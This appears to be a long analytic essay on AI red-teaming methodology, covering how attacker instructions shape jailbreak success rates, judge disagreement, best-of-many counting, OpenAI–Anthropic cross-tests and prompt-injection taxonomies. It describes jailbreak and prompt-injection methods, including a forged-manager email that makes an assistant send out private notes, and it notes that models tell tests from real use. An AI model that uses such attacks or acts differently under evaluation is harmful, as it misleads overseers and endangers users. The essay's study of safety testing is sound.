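| Dimension | One end of the range | The other end |
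|---|---|---|
| Risk area | Any harmful behaviour | One named area, such as medicine |
| Length | A single line | More than 500 words |
| Examples | None | Complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None | Several categories, each with criteria |
| Attackers' expertise | No requirement | Licensed professionals |
| Target and attack surface | A chat window | Direct software access to a system that can take actions |
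| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions | An order to ignore ethical limits |
| Roles | Writing attacks only | Separate roles for attacking, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards | A score fed back during the attack |
| Form of the results | Free | A fixed template |
| Time | 30 minutes | Two weeks |
| Scheduling | Everyone together at an event | Each attacker alone, at any hour |
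| Incentives | A fixed payment | Prize money, or an appeal to help make AI safe |

Instructions for people and for models differ most in their rules of conduct. People are usually told what they must not do, such as delete data, while attacking models are often told that no law or ethical rule binds them, probably because their safety training would otherwise make them refuse. One exercise limited each message to 30 words, which ruled out any attack that needs a long story.

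Two exercises can test the same system for the same harm under instructions that have almost nothing in common. Outsiders often can't compare the instructions, because some organisations withhold theirs to prevent misuse and others publish results without describing the instructions they used.

### Forty-five versions of five texts

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations had given to human attackers. They came from Anthropic (in 2022), Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). KAIST's set was the shortest, at 73 words, and AISI's the longest, at 373.

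A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each of five texts for three risk domains at three levels of specificity, producing 45 versions. The domains were physical harm, psychological harm and autonomy harm, which means the loss of control over one's own decisions, identity or output. For physical harm, the least specific version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

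The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version. These failed when sent unchanged, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an established method in which the attacking model reads the target's reply and a score, then revises its attempt. They ran every attack against five models with downloadable weights, three from Mistral's family and two from the GLM family. Of the 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each reply from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counted as a success. The attacker, the method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

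| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features had statistically significant effects, though only barely for definitions (p = 0.042). When the analysis controlled for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of the order in the table.

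### Specificity and subject

The averages for specificity combine two different patterns. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy harm and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The later rise in the overall rate came entirely from psychological harm.

The target model mattered too. On GLM-5.2, which is heavily guarded, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broadest instructions and about 5% under the other two. Feffer and colleagues think that explicit requests for severe harm trigger refusals while vaguer ones get past the model's safeguards. If so, broad instructions may have raised the success rate partly by producing milder attacks. The opening attacks printed in the study include questions about burglary and false identity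 papers from the broad versions, while those from the most specific versions mostly concern weapons, poisons and suicide. A team that rewrote its instructions only to raise its success rate might therefore find failures that are less serious.

As the instructions became more specific, their subject also changed. In the autonomy domain, the broadest version dealt with control over one's decisions, the next with copyright and trademarks, and the narrowest with a long passage from a particular novel. A model's safeguards may be stronger or weaker for copyright than for a user's independence. Because the experiment used only one subtopic and one example in each domain, it can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of topic.

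### Features that came with the templates

Feffer and colleagues assigned the risk domain and the level of specificity, but the length, examples and definitions came from the original texts. Only Anthropic's and AISI's texts contained examples, and only Meta's and AISI's contained definitions. An apparent effect of examples or definitions could therefore be due to some other feature of these texts.

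The published averages suggest how large such peculiarities might be. AISI's text is in both the pair with examples and the pair with definitions, so the gap between the pairs must come from Anthropic's and Meta's texts. If the unusable results were spread evenly, Anthropic's versions succeeded about 2 × (21.7 − 15.1) = 13 percentage points more often than Meta's. The averages for the texts without examples and without definitions give the same answer, 3 × (18.7 − 14.4) = 13.

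Meta's text has definitions and no examples, but it also has the 30-word limit and includes a warning to avoid clearly offensive wording. Many of the opening attacks the model wrote from it were short remarks about feeling low, which gave a target little to refuse. The word limit could explain the gap just as well as the definitions could. Feffer and colleagues accept that differences between the texts as a whole may have caused these results.

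The finding on length has the same weakness. They suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones supply material for an elaborate pretext, while medium ones restrict the attacker without helping it enough. They illustrate this by comparing attacks from a short, a medium and a long version, but these versions derive from KAIST's, Gray Swan's and Anthropic's texts, which differ in much more than length.

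The significance tests probably overstate the certainty as well. Each version supplied up to 500 of the results, so one oddly worded version could affect hundreds of them. The statistical model allowed for differences between source texts, domains and targets, but not between the 45 versions.

### How much instructions matter beside the target

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model to test. A typical change of risk domain in the instructions multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplied them by about 1.31. From a success rate of 17%, roughly the average here, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

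Strictly, these figures describe a step of one standard deviation from the average. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* describes an alternative, the median odds ratio, which compares pairs of groups picked at random:

median odds ratio = exp(0.95 × √variance)

The variances in the red-teaming study were 0.046 between domains and 0.074 between targets, which give ratios of about 1.23 and 1.30. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference. The small number of groups is a bigger problem. With only three domains, the usual 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

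The comparison also depends on which models are targeted. Feffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth target, a leading commercial model that they do not name. The variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035, so a typical change of target now multiplied or divided the odds of success by about 5.7. Starting from a success rate of 17%, dividing the odds by 5.7 lowers the rate to about 3.5%. Domain and target therefore have nearly equal effects among the five open models, which come from two families, but not once a much better defended model is added.

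Another measure is how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. Specificity, length, examples and definitions together account for about 6%, and adding the domain, the source text and the target brings the total to about 10%. Such shares tend to be low in this type of analysis. As *A Multilevel Analysis of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Effect on Preterm Births in Georgia* explains for a medical question, the variance between individual cases is fixed at 3.29. The four instruction features contribute 0.228 and the three groupings 0.141, so the features' share is

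0.228 / (0.228 + 0.141 + 3.29) ≈ 6.2%.

Among the original five targets, the four features explain more than the choice of target does (0.228 against 0.074), but knowing all four would hardly help predict whether a particular attack will work.

### The replication with a frontier model

Feffer and colleagues report the same patterns when they used the unnamed model as a target and when they used a version of it as the attacker, but the detailed results are more mixed. For the new target alone, specificity and examples were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.049), definitions were more clearly significant, and length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, was not significant (p = 0.328).

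In the second check, the frontier model rewrote the instructions and produced a new set of attacks, which succeeded more often than the old ones. Specificity and length again had clear effects. Examples and definitions became significant only after the researchers removed the term for the source text from their analysis. They removed it because examples and definitions never vary within a text, so the term overlaps with both. But without it, any other difference between the five texts can look like an effect of their examples or definitions. Five texts are too few to tell these explanations apart, however many attacks come from each. Only specificity remained significant in both checks without a change to the analysis.

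### Is coverage a design decision?

From these results, Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever designs an exercise largely decides its coverage, rather than discovering it by running the exercise. However, they measured success rates, not how many attack classes each version of the instructions produced.

A higher success rate can go with a narrower range of attacks, as it did in the AutoPI tests. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) studied an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker's successful attacks were less varied than its attacks as a whole. Attempts that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so an attacker rewarded only for success comes to favour attacks like those that have already worked.

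*PersonaTeaming* (2026) tests the effect of wording more directly by varying the character that an attacking model is told to adopt. Fixed characters based on ordinary users made the prompts more varied but less successful than those from the same method without characters. Fixed red-teamer characters raised the success rate but sometimes reduced variety. User characters that a model generated during the test increased variety by 13% and the success rate by 5%. The variety figure measures how much the prompts differ from one another, not how many attack classes they include.

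Including examples in the instructions may well make attackers more successful but reduce coverage. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 studies of people working on design problems and found that those who saw examples produced ideas that fell into fewer categories and were closer to the examples, though also more novel. Crowdworkers show a similar tendency. *LINGO* (2023) describes a reading-comprehension dataset in which 70% of the examples in the instructions opened with the same phrasing, as did about 62% of the questions that workers then wrote.

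Such repetition is common. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets and found that, on average, 73% of the examples for a dataset shared one pattern. Models may be just as susceptible. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they can fixate on whatever is already in the text, because they produce each word from what came before. A red team that adds three role-play examples to its instructions might succeed more often but try fewer other methods. Varied examples would be a sensible precaution, though the 2026 experiment did not test them.

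Another difficulty is that the attackers were models, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations cannot replace research with people. For instance, they suggest that definitions lower success because they may trigger a model's safety training, which human attackers don't have. KAIST's human attackers also received cards with strategy hints, while the model received only a placeholder for them.

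Studies of models as stand-ins for people give some reason to expect the broad patterns to carry over to human red-teamers. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from published psychology experiments, often with larger effects than in humans. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The red-teaming experiment's finding that the effect of specificity depended on the risk domain is an interaction of this kind. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, also found that small changes in wording that greatly altered the meaning affected models and people differently. The percentages from the red-teaming experiment are therefore a poor guide to how a human team would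 respond to the same edits.

A narrower conclusion still holds, which is that whoever writes the instructions decides which harms the attackers look for. A team that looked only for copyright violations has no evidence about encouragement of self-harm. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about the threat model, which determines both what testers may try and what counts as a harmful output. These points don't depend on the experiment, which adds that rewording can change an automated attacker's success rate by several percentage points with almost no effort. But instructions don't determine everything that happens within their limits, as the role-play attacks by Anthropic's staff showed.

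The attacks printed in the study suggest that wording can change the kind of attack as well as its success. For physical harm, the versions of Gray Swan's text, which was written for security testers, led the model to propose checking whether a roof hatch would open without a key and inspecting the locks on an electrical room. Anthropic's text led to direct questions about weapons and burglary. The study prints at most three opening attacks for each version, too few to show how general the difference is. But there are 4,500 in all, and Feffer and colleagues offer the raw data to researchers on request. Researchers could label those attacks by class and compare the attempted coverage of the 45 versions without running new attacks.

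## When the results of two red teams can be compared

Two red teams can follow the same instructions, attack the same model and still report very different results. Sometimes one team found something that the other missed. Other times the teams counted successes differently, relied on different judges, or would have got different results if they had repeated the test. A reader who sees only the two success rates can't tell which explanation applies.

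### An attack, a rate and a range

A team that checks another team's work might try to reproduce a particular attack, the attack success rate, or the range of attacks tried. Reproducing one of these doesn't mean the others can be reproduced. In the email assistant example, Team A could resend one of Team B's forged emails and see it work again. That would confirm the flaw, but the teams' success rates would still be far apart, and Team A's own test would have left out half of the attack classes.

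Two red teams can have the same success rate but use different ranges of attacks. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had language models break into a server with deliberate weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini each exploited the database of an online shop in 69 of 100 runs, but Claude's runs followed 28 distinct strategies and GPT-4o-mini's followed 98. A strategy here is the order in which a run moves through the stages of a break-in, so longer runs are more likely to look unique, and GPT-4o-mini's were about twice as long. Server failures also cut short many of Claude's runs, and the two models ran at different randomness settings. The counts are therefore poor evidence of which model is more inventive, but they show a difference in the recorded attacks that the success rates alone would not have revealed.

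Two results can also match in range but differ in success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, passed the same 520 replies from one model to several automated judges. One judge counted 1.9% of the attacks as successful and another 7.7%. Even when the rate and range both stay the same, a particular attack may work one day and fail the next.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises claims that one system is safer than another, or one attack method stronger, when the evidence is a pair of success rates. It does not criticise red-teaming used to find flaws to repair, because an attack can prove that a failure exists without measuring anything. A developer who wants to repair a flaw may need only one attack that works.

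### What a success rate estimates

Suppose one jailbreak succeeds in 65% of tests and another in 40%. The first clearly did better in those tests, but anyone who concludes that it is the better jailbreak is also making a claim about tests that nobody ran. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the usual treatment. Doctors care about the trial because it helps them predict how future patients will do. They also have to decide whether three-year survival is the right measure of a better drug, given its side effects and cost.

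A success rate is likewise an estimate of something that the team can't observe directly, namely the probability that an attack would succeed under stated circumstances. Chouldechova and colleagues define those circumstances with a threat model that has three parts:

M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the success criterion, an ideal rule for deciding whether a reply is a failure of the target. D is the distribution of goals, which specifies the harmful requests that matter and how often each comes up. C stands for the conditions, including the attacker's resources, information and access to the target. The team also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Together these define the quantity that the success rate estimates, which Chouldechova and colleagues write as α.

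Two success rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another lacks conceptual coherence, however many patients took part, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

Red teams can differ on any part of the threat model. For example, instructions that name a narrower subject change D, and a longer exercise changes C. The realism of the test environment may matter too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so two teams could send identical attacks and observe different behaviour if one team's set-up looked more artificial.

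### One attempt or the best of many

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success each time someone tries it, and the attempts are independent. A team that tries once per goal will report a success rate of about 5%. Another team allows 20 attempts per goal and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so this team will report

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

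The model, the attack and the judge are the same for both teams. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because it often means the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked.

Converting one figure into the other is harder than the formula suggests, because some goals are easier than others. In each column below, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average.

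| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 5% chance | Half the goals have a 10% chance, half have none | One goal in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

An average success rate of 5% per attempt can become anything from 5% to 64% after 20 attempts, depending on how the successes are spread across goals. A team needs the results for each goal to work out the figure.

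Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, an older open model. The original researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a rival, GCG. For GCG, they refined each attack over 500 steps and then sampled one reply. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to select the most harmful one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent replies would succeed 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these two figures don't show that it is.

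To measure the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 replies per request at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

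They also sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 attempts per request, had reported 88% for the best jailbreak on this model and under 60% for most of the others. Its baseline allowed only one attempt per request without a jailbreak, and 31% of those attempts succeeded. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

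Some researchers apply the opposite rule. *Jailbreak-Zero* counts an attack as successful only if all five replies are unsafe. An attack that works half the time would pass that test about 3% of the time, but would pass a test requiring only one unsafe reply in five about 97% of the time. Teams that keep the result of every attempt can calculate both figures later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough. They also found that papers often didn't define success clearly.

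### Whose verdict counts as a success

Two teams that aim to measure the same quantity can still measure it badly, and one source of error is the list of harmful requests. The 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which Chouldechova and colleagues do not regard as a breach of any provider's policy. They also reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original researchers had presented a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed to follow the policy.

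The judge is another source of error. If it recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates nevertheless come out at 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one model's replies, but 76% and 16% on the other's. Using the same judge for both models, or even checking that it is equally accurate on both, is therefore not enough. The teams would need to know which kinds of mistake it makes on each.

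False alarms matter most when the target is well defended. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes would be failed attacks.

Many researchers never define what they want the judge to detect. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave none, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judging model.

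Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They collected 2,080 replies from two older open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, under two attacks, and gave them to eight automated judges taken from the papers they had reviewed. One judge only searched for refusal phrases, three were trained classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also hand-labelled the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks, GCG.

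The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of these replies and unanimously accepted ten. They split over the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes. So the judges agreed on about 89% of the replies, mostly because the attack had obviously failed, but they disagreed on most of the replies that determine a success rate.

The judges disagreed partly about what counts as harm. When a model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other judges treated it as a parody. Other disagreements came from errors, such as when OpenAI's moderation classifier, which is given only the reply, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the threshold. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when a 3 or more counted as a success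 and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of red-teaming tests, gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, whereas OpenAI's classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap from OpenAI's classifier was statistically significant, and the wrongly flagged refusals account for most of that gap.

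The judges did all agree that the other attack, which alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals, was more successful than GCG, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. A gap that large is unlikely to depend on the judge, but a gap of three or four points easily could. The human labels aren't definitive either, because they come from one person, who could not check every factual claim in the replies. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, test the judge on a small labelled sample, and consider repeating any comparison with a second judge.

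### How far repeated runs of the same tester agree

Two red teams could settle all of these questions in advance and still get different results by chance. The best measurements of this variation come from AI systems that test ordinary software, not AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about AI red-teaming.

Erdem gave four models the same instructions and target, a server with three vulnerable services, and ran each model 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder, a small open model, in 25. Earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times, according to a survey Erdem cites. If two teams had each run GPT-4o-mini once, about half the time only one of them would have seen it break into all three services (2 × 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 49%). Ten runs would have produced between three and eight full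 successes about 95% of the time, so two careful teams could have reported 30% and 80%. Even with 100 runs, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way.

Claude's result also shows that a condition nobody intended to test can easily affect a rate. Overloaded Anthropic servers cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and the other 61 all succeeded. In an earlier draft, Erdem counted the interruptions as safety refusals, a mistake found only in a full check of the logs. Another team running the same experiment when the servers were less busy might have reported a rate close to 100%.

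Repeated runs can also turn up different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched the code of one real product for security flaws with 24 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They ran each combination twice and measured the overlap between the two runs:

J = flaws found in both runs / flaws found in either run

The overlap (J) between a combination's two runs ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. On average, one run finds (1 + J)/2 of the flaws that the two runs find together, which is 68% for the least consistent combination and 91% for the most consistent. The most productive combination, built on the open model GLM-5.3, found an average of 121 flaws per run and 160 different flaws across both, so the two runs had 82 in common. Someone who compared only each run's count could easily miss how much the lists differed.

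All the combinations together found 265 distinct flaws. GLM-5.3's two runs found 60.4% of them. Thirty-eight of the flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that testers should repeat their runs and combine several models.

Some of the variation may come from filtering, because each model reviewed its own reports and discarded those it no longer judged correct. A run's list could therefore omit a flaw that the model had initially found. Across all the runs, the models discarded 455 real flaws that they had not kept in another form, and kept 3,979. Two runs are also too few to measure any one combination's consistency precisely.

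Repeated tests of an AI model might agree even less. The code that Galea Curmi and Wilde searched stayed the same between runs, so all the variation came from the testers. A language model's replies vary too. But the tests might agree more if the model has a few weaknesses so obvious that every team finds them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. It tested whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it invents facts, and whether it deceives people or breaks its promises in difficult situations. Anthropic's tests included cooperation with misuse, as well as whistleblowing and "bizarre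 behavior", which OpenAI describes as less conventional areas.

OpenAI warned that the results were not directly comparable. In one test, it replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, but attacks designed around one model's weaknesses may not work against another. A similar bias could have affected the deception tests, because OpenAI had developed nearly all of them against its own smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. However, those tests showed almost no difference between the two companies' models.

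Judge errors also affected the comparison. On a jailbreak test with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the automated judge. It often marked a reply as harmful when the model had steered the user towards something safe instead of refusing outright, and the Claude models steered users this way more often.

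In one test, OpenAI told the models to act as a mathematics tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off and o3 both resisted most of the attempts. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority but gave in more often to claims that the rules had changed, while o3 showed the opposite pattern. A team that tried only appeals to authority could therefore have ranked the two models in the opposite order from a team that tried only claims that the rules had changed.

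According to VentureBeat, both companies did find that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse. Because the companies ran different tests, this agreement is more convincing than if they had repeated a single test. But OpenAI gives no figure for how many attacks or attack classes the two sets of tests shared, so we can't tell from the exercise how much of the possible range either company covered. Both companies tested the same four OpenAI models, and someone with the companies' logs might still be able to work it out.

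A second exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did not take place. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had discussed a new agreement earlier that year. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, the agreement would have been legally binding and covered only models already on sale, and neither company would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage.

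### Joint tests by national institutes

Government AI safety institutes have worked together more regularly. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run on one model. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) describes the trial as a way to begin clarifying best practice. The next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders of that exercise.

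In July 2025 the institutes announced a third exercise, on agents, meaning AI systems that plan and use tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants divided the work. Three members of the network ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

South Korea and Singapore then jointly tested whether agents leak data during routine work such as customer service. The test involved no attacker, so it was not strictly red-teaming, but Singapore AISI's report on it, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, notes the familiar difficulty that human and automated judges may disagree about an agent's behaviour because they view the task and its context differently.

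UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the institutes came together to "align their approaches". Such exercises can show whether different teams get the same result from the same test, but not how much the teams' own ideas for attacks would overlap, because the participants agree on a common approach beforehand. To measure that overlap, the institutes would have to plan their attacks separately and then compare them, using a shared rule for when two differently worded attacks count as the same.

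## Taxonomies of attack classes and how they differ

Two red teams that share a taxonomy can treat their attacks as the same kind if they belong to the same class. But there are many taxonomies, so the teams would first have to agree on one. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 published schemes for classifying prompt injections and jailbreaks, and found that most sort attacks by different criteria, or by several at once. Damianakis and Psounis also offer their own taxonomy of prompt injection, PIAtlas.

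### What a taxonomy needs before anyone can count over it

A list of attacks can be useful for training staff or setting priorities and still be a poor basis for calculating the percentage of attack classes tested. For that calculation, the list should sort attacks by a single principle into classes that don't overlap. There should also be some reason to think the list is complete, rules for classifying attacks that different people apply in the same way, and a procedure for revising the list.

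Suppose a list of attack classes contains privacy leaks, role-play and email. One attack that uses role-play in an email to obtain private data would cover all three entries, so a team could report 100% coverage after a single attempt. The entries belong on three separate axes of a coverage map.

Classes on one axis can still overlap, because attackers combine methods. For example, an email might claim authority and also disguise some of its words. Some schemes put such an attack under its main method, but which method is the main one is a matter of opinion. Others put it in a class for mixed attacks, whose members may have nothing in common. Damianakis and Psounis instead classify pieces of the text, so the attack gets one label for the claim of authority and another for the disguised words.

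Labelling an attack with every class it uses keeps the classes separate but lets one attack count as a test of several. A single attack that used all six PIAtlas classes would give an attempted coverage of 100%. If it failed, nobody would know whether a simpler attack from one of those classes would have worked. Recording combinations as well as classes would show that the classes had only been tested together. Six classes allow 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, and 41 of them occur in the benchmark attacks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled.

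Completeness is harder to judge, because a complete list must also cover attacks that nobody has thought of. Adding a class called "other" makes any list complete, but a team that has tried one attack from that class has learned almost nothing about the rest of it. A list of known attacks has no proper place for a new one, though a list derived from how the target works may have one if it describes the target correctly.

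Two teams can run identical tests and report different coverage if they label the attacks differently. For example, one might label a message that includes a claim of its own importance as emphasis, while the other labels it as social pressure. Written rules can settle which label applies, but the only way to check whether people apply the rules consistently is to have them label the same attacks independently and compare the results.

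Every list will also need new entries as attackers invent new methods. If a team has tested all six classes on a list and the list's makers add a seventh, the team's coverage drops from 100% to 86%. The lower figure is accurate because the team never tested the new class, but coverage figures from different versions of a list are not comparable. Small changes are easy to miss. For example, PIAtlas has 131 sub-techniques, while the closely related list that AutoPI uses has 132.

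### One email in five schemes

Even an ordinary attack shows how much the published schemes differ. A stranger sends the email assistant a plain-prose message that claims to be from the user's manager and asks the assistant to forward private meeting notes to an outside address.

PIAtlas and four other schemes could be used to classify this email. NIST (2025) published a taxonomy of attacks on every kind of machine learning. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods modelled on its older ATT&CK catalogue for computer networks. OWASP, a community of software-security specialists, ranks the top ten risks for applications built on language models. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a matrix of attacks drawn from 932 research papers.

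| Scheme | What it sorts on | Where the email goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 edition | Type of system, stage in its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Indirect prompt injection, aimed at a breach of privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS, August 2026 | The attacker's purpose at each step, then the technique | Indirect prompt injection, then removal of data through an agent's tool |
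| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | Importance of the risk | Prompt injection, but also sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |
| Matrix from 932 papers | The attacker's target and the defence bypassed | Indirect injection or persuasion, aimed at tools or at information |
| PIAtlas | How the text is written to influence the model | Instruction manipulation and social engineering |

If the attacker had imitated the format of a system notice instead of claiming to be the manager, the email would move in PIAtlas from social engineering to structural spoofing, the class for forged formatting. According to Damianakis and Psounis, neither NIST's taxonomy nor OWASP's has a category for forged formatting, so the email's category would not change in either. A team using either taxonomy could run only one of these tests and tick an entry that covers both.

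ATLAS names some methods of this kind but arranges them by the attacker's purpose at each step. The email needs at least two entries, one for getting the instruction to the model and one for getting the notes out. This arrangement helps an investigator reconstruct an incident. In a coverage report, though, a blank entry for a late step might only mean that the team's attacks failed earlier.

OWASP's list is a poor basis for measuring coverage by counting entries. OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide to the most critical risks, so it leaves out others by design. The ten entries, listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are also of different kinds. Prompt injection is a method, misinformation and sensitive information disclosure are outcomes, and excessive agency (giving an AI system more freedom to act than it needs) is a design weakness. The email involves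 three of the ten entries, so one attempt could count as covering 30% of the list.

*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition. The new ranking may change what a developer fixes first, but it adds no attack for a red team to try. A separate document, OWASP's *Solutions Landscape*, contains a "red teaming taxonomy" that classifies what security teams and their tools can do at each stage of their work. Covering all of it would show what a team can do, but not which attacks it had run.

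NIST is revising its taxonomy. It published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin et al., 2026), on November 9 and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft's abstract describes the same hierarchy as before, from types of machine learning down to what the attacker knows. The 2025 edition added an index for referring to individual attacks. Vassilev, that edition's lead author, suggested in a presentation that companies could use the index to build products that check compliance. Organisations could also use it in coverage records, but only for the distinctions that NIST makes.

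### A matrix built from the research literature

Iyer and colleagues wanted to know which attacks the research literature describes and which of those the standard benchmarks test. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every attack that the 932 papers mention, except attacks on the training process. This gave 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks. One method, GCG, appeared under 29 different names.

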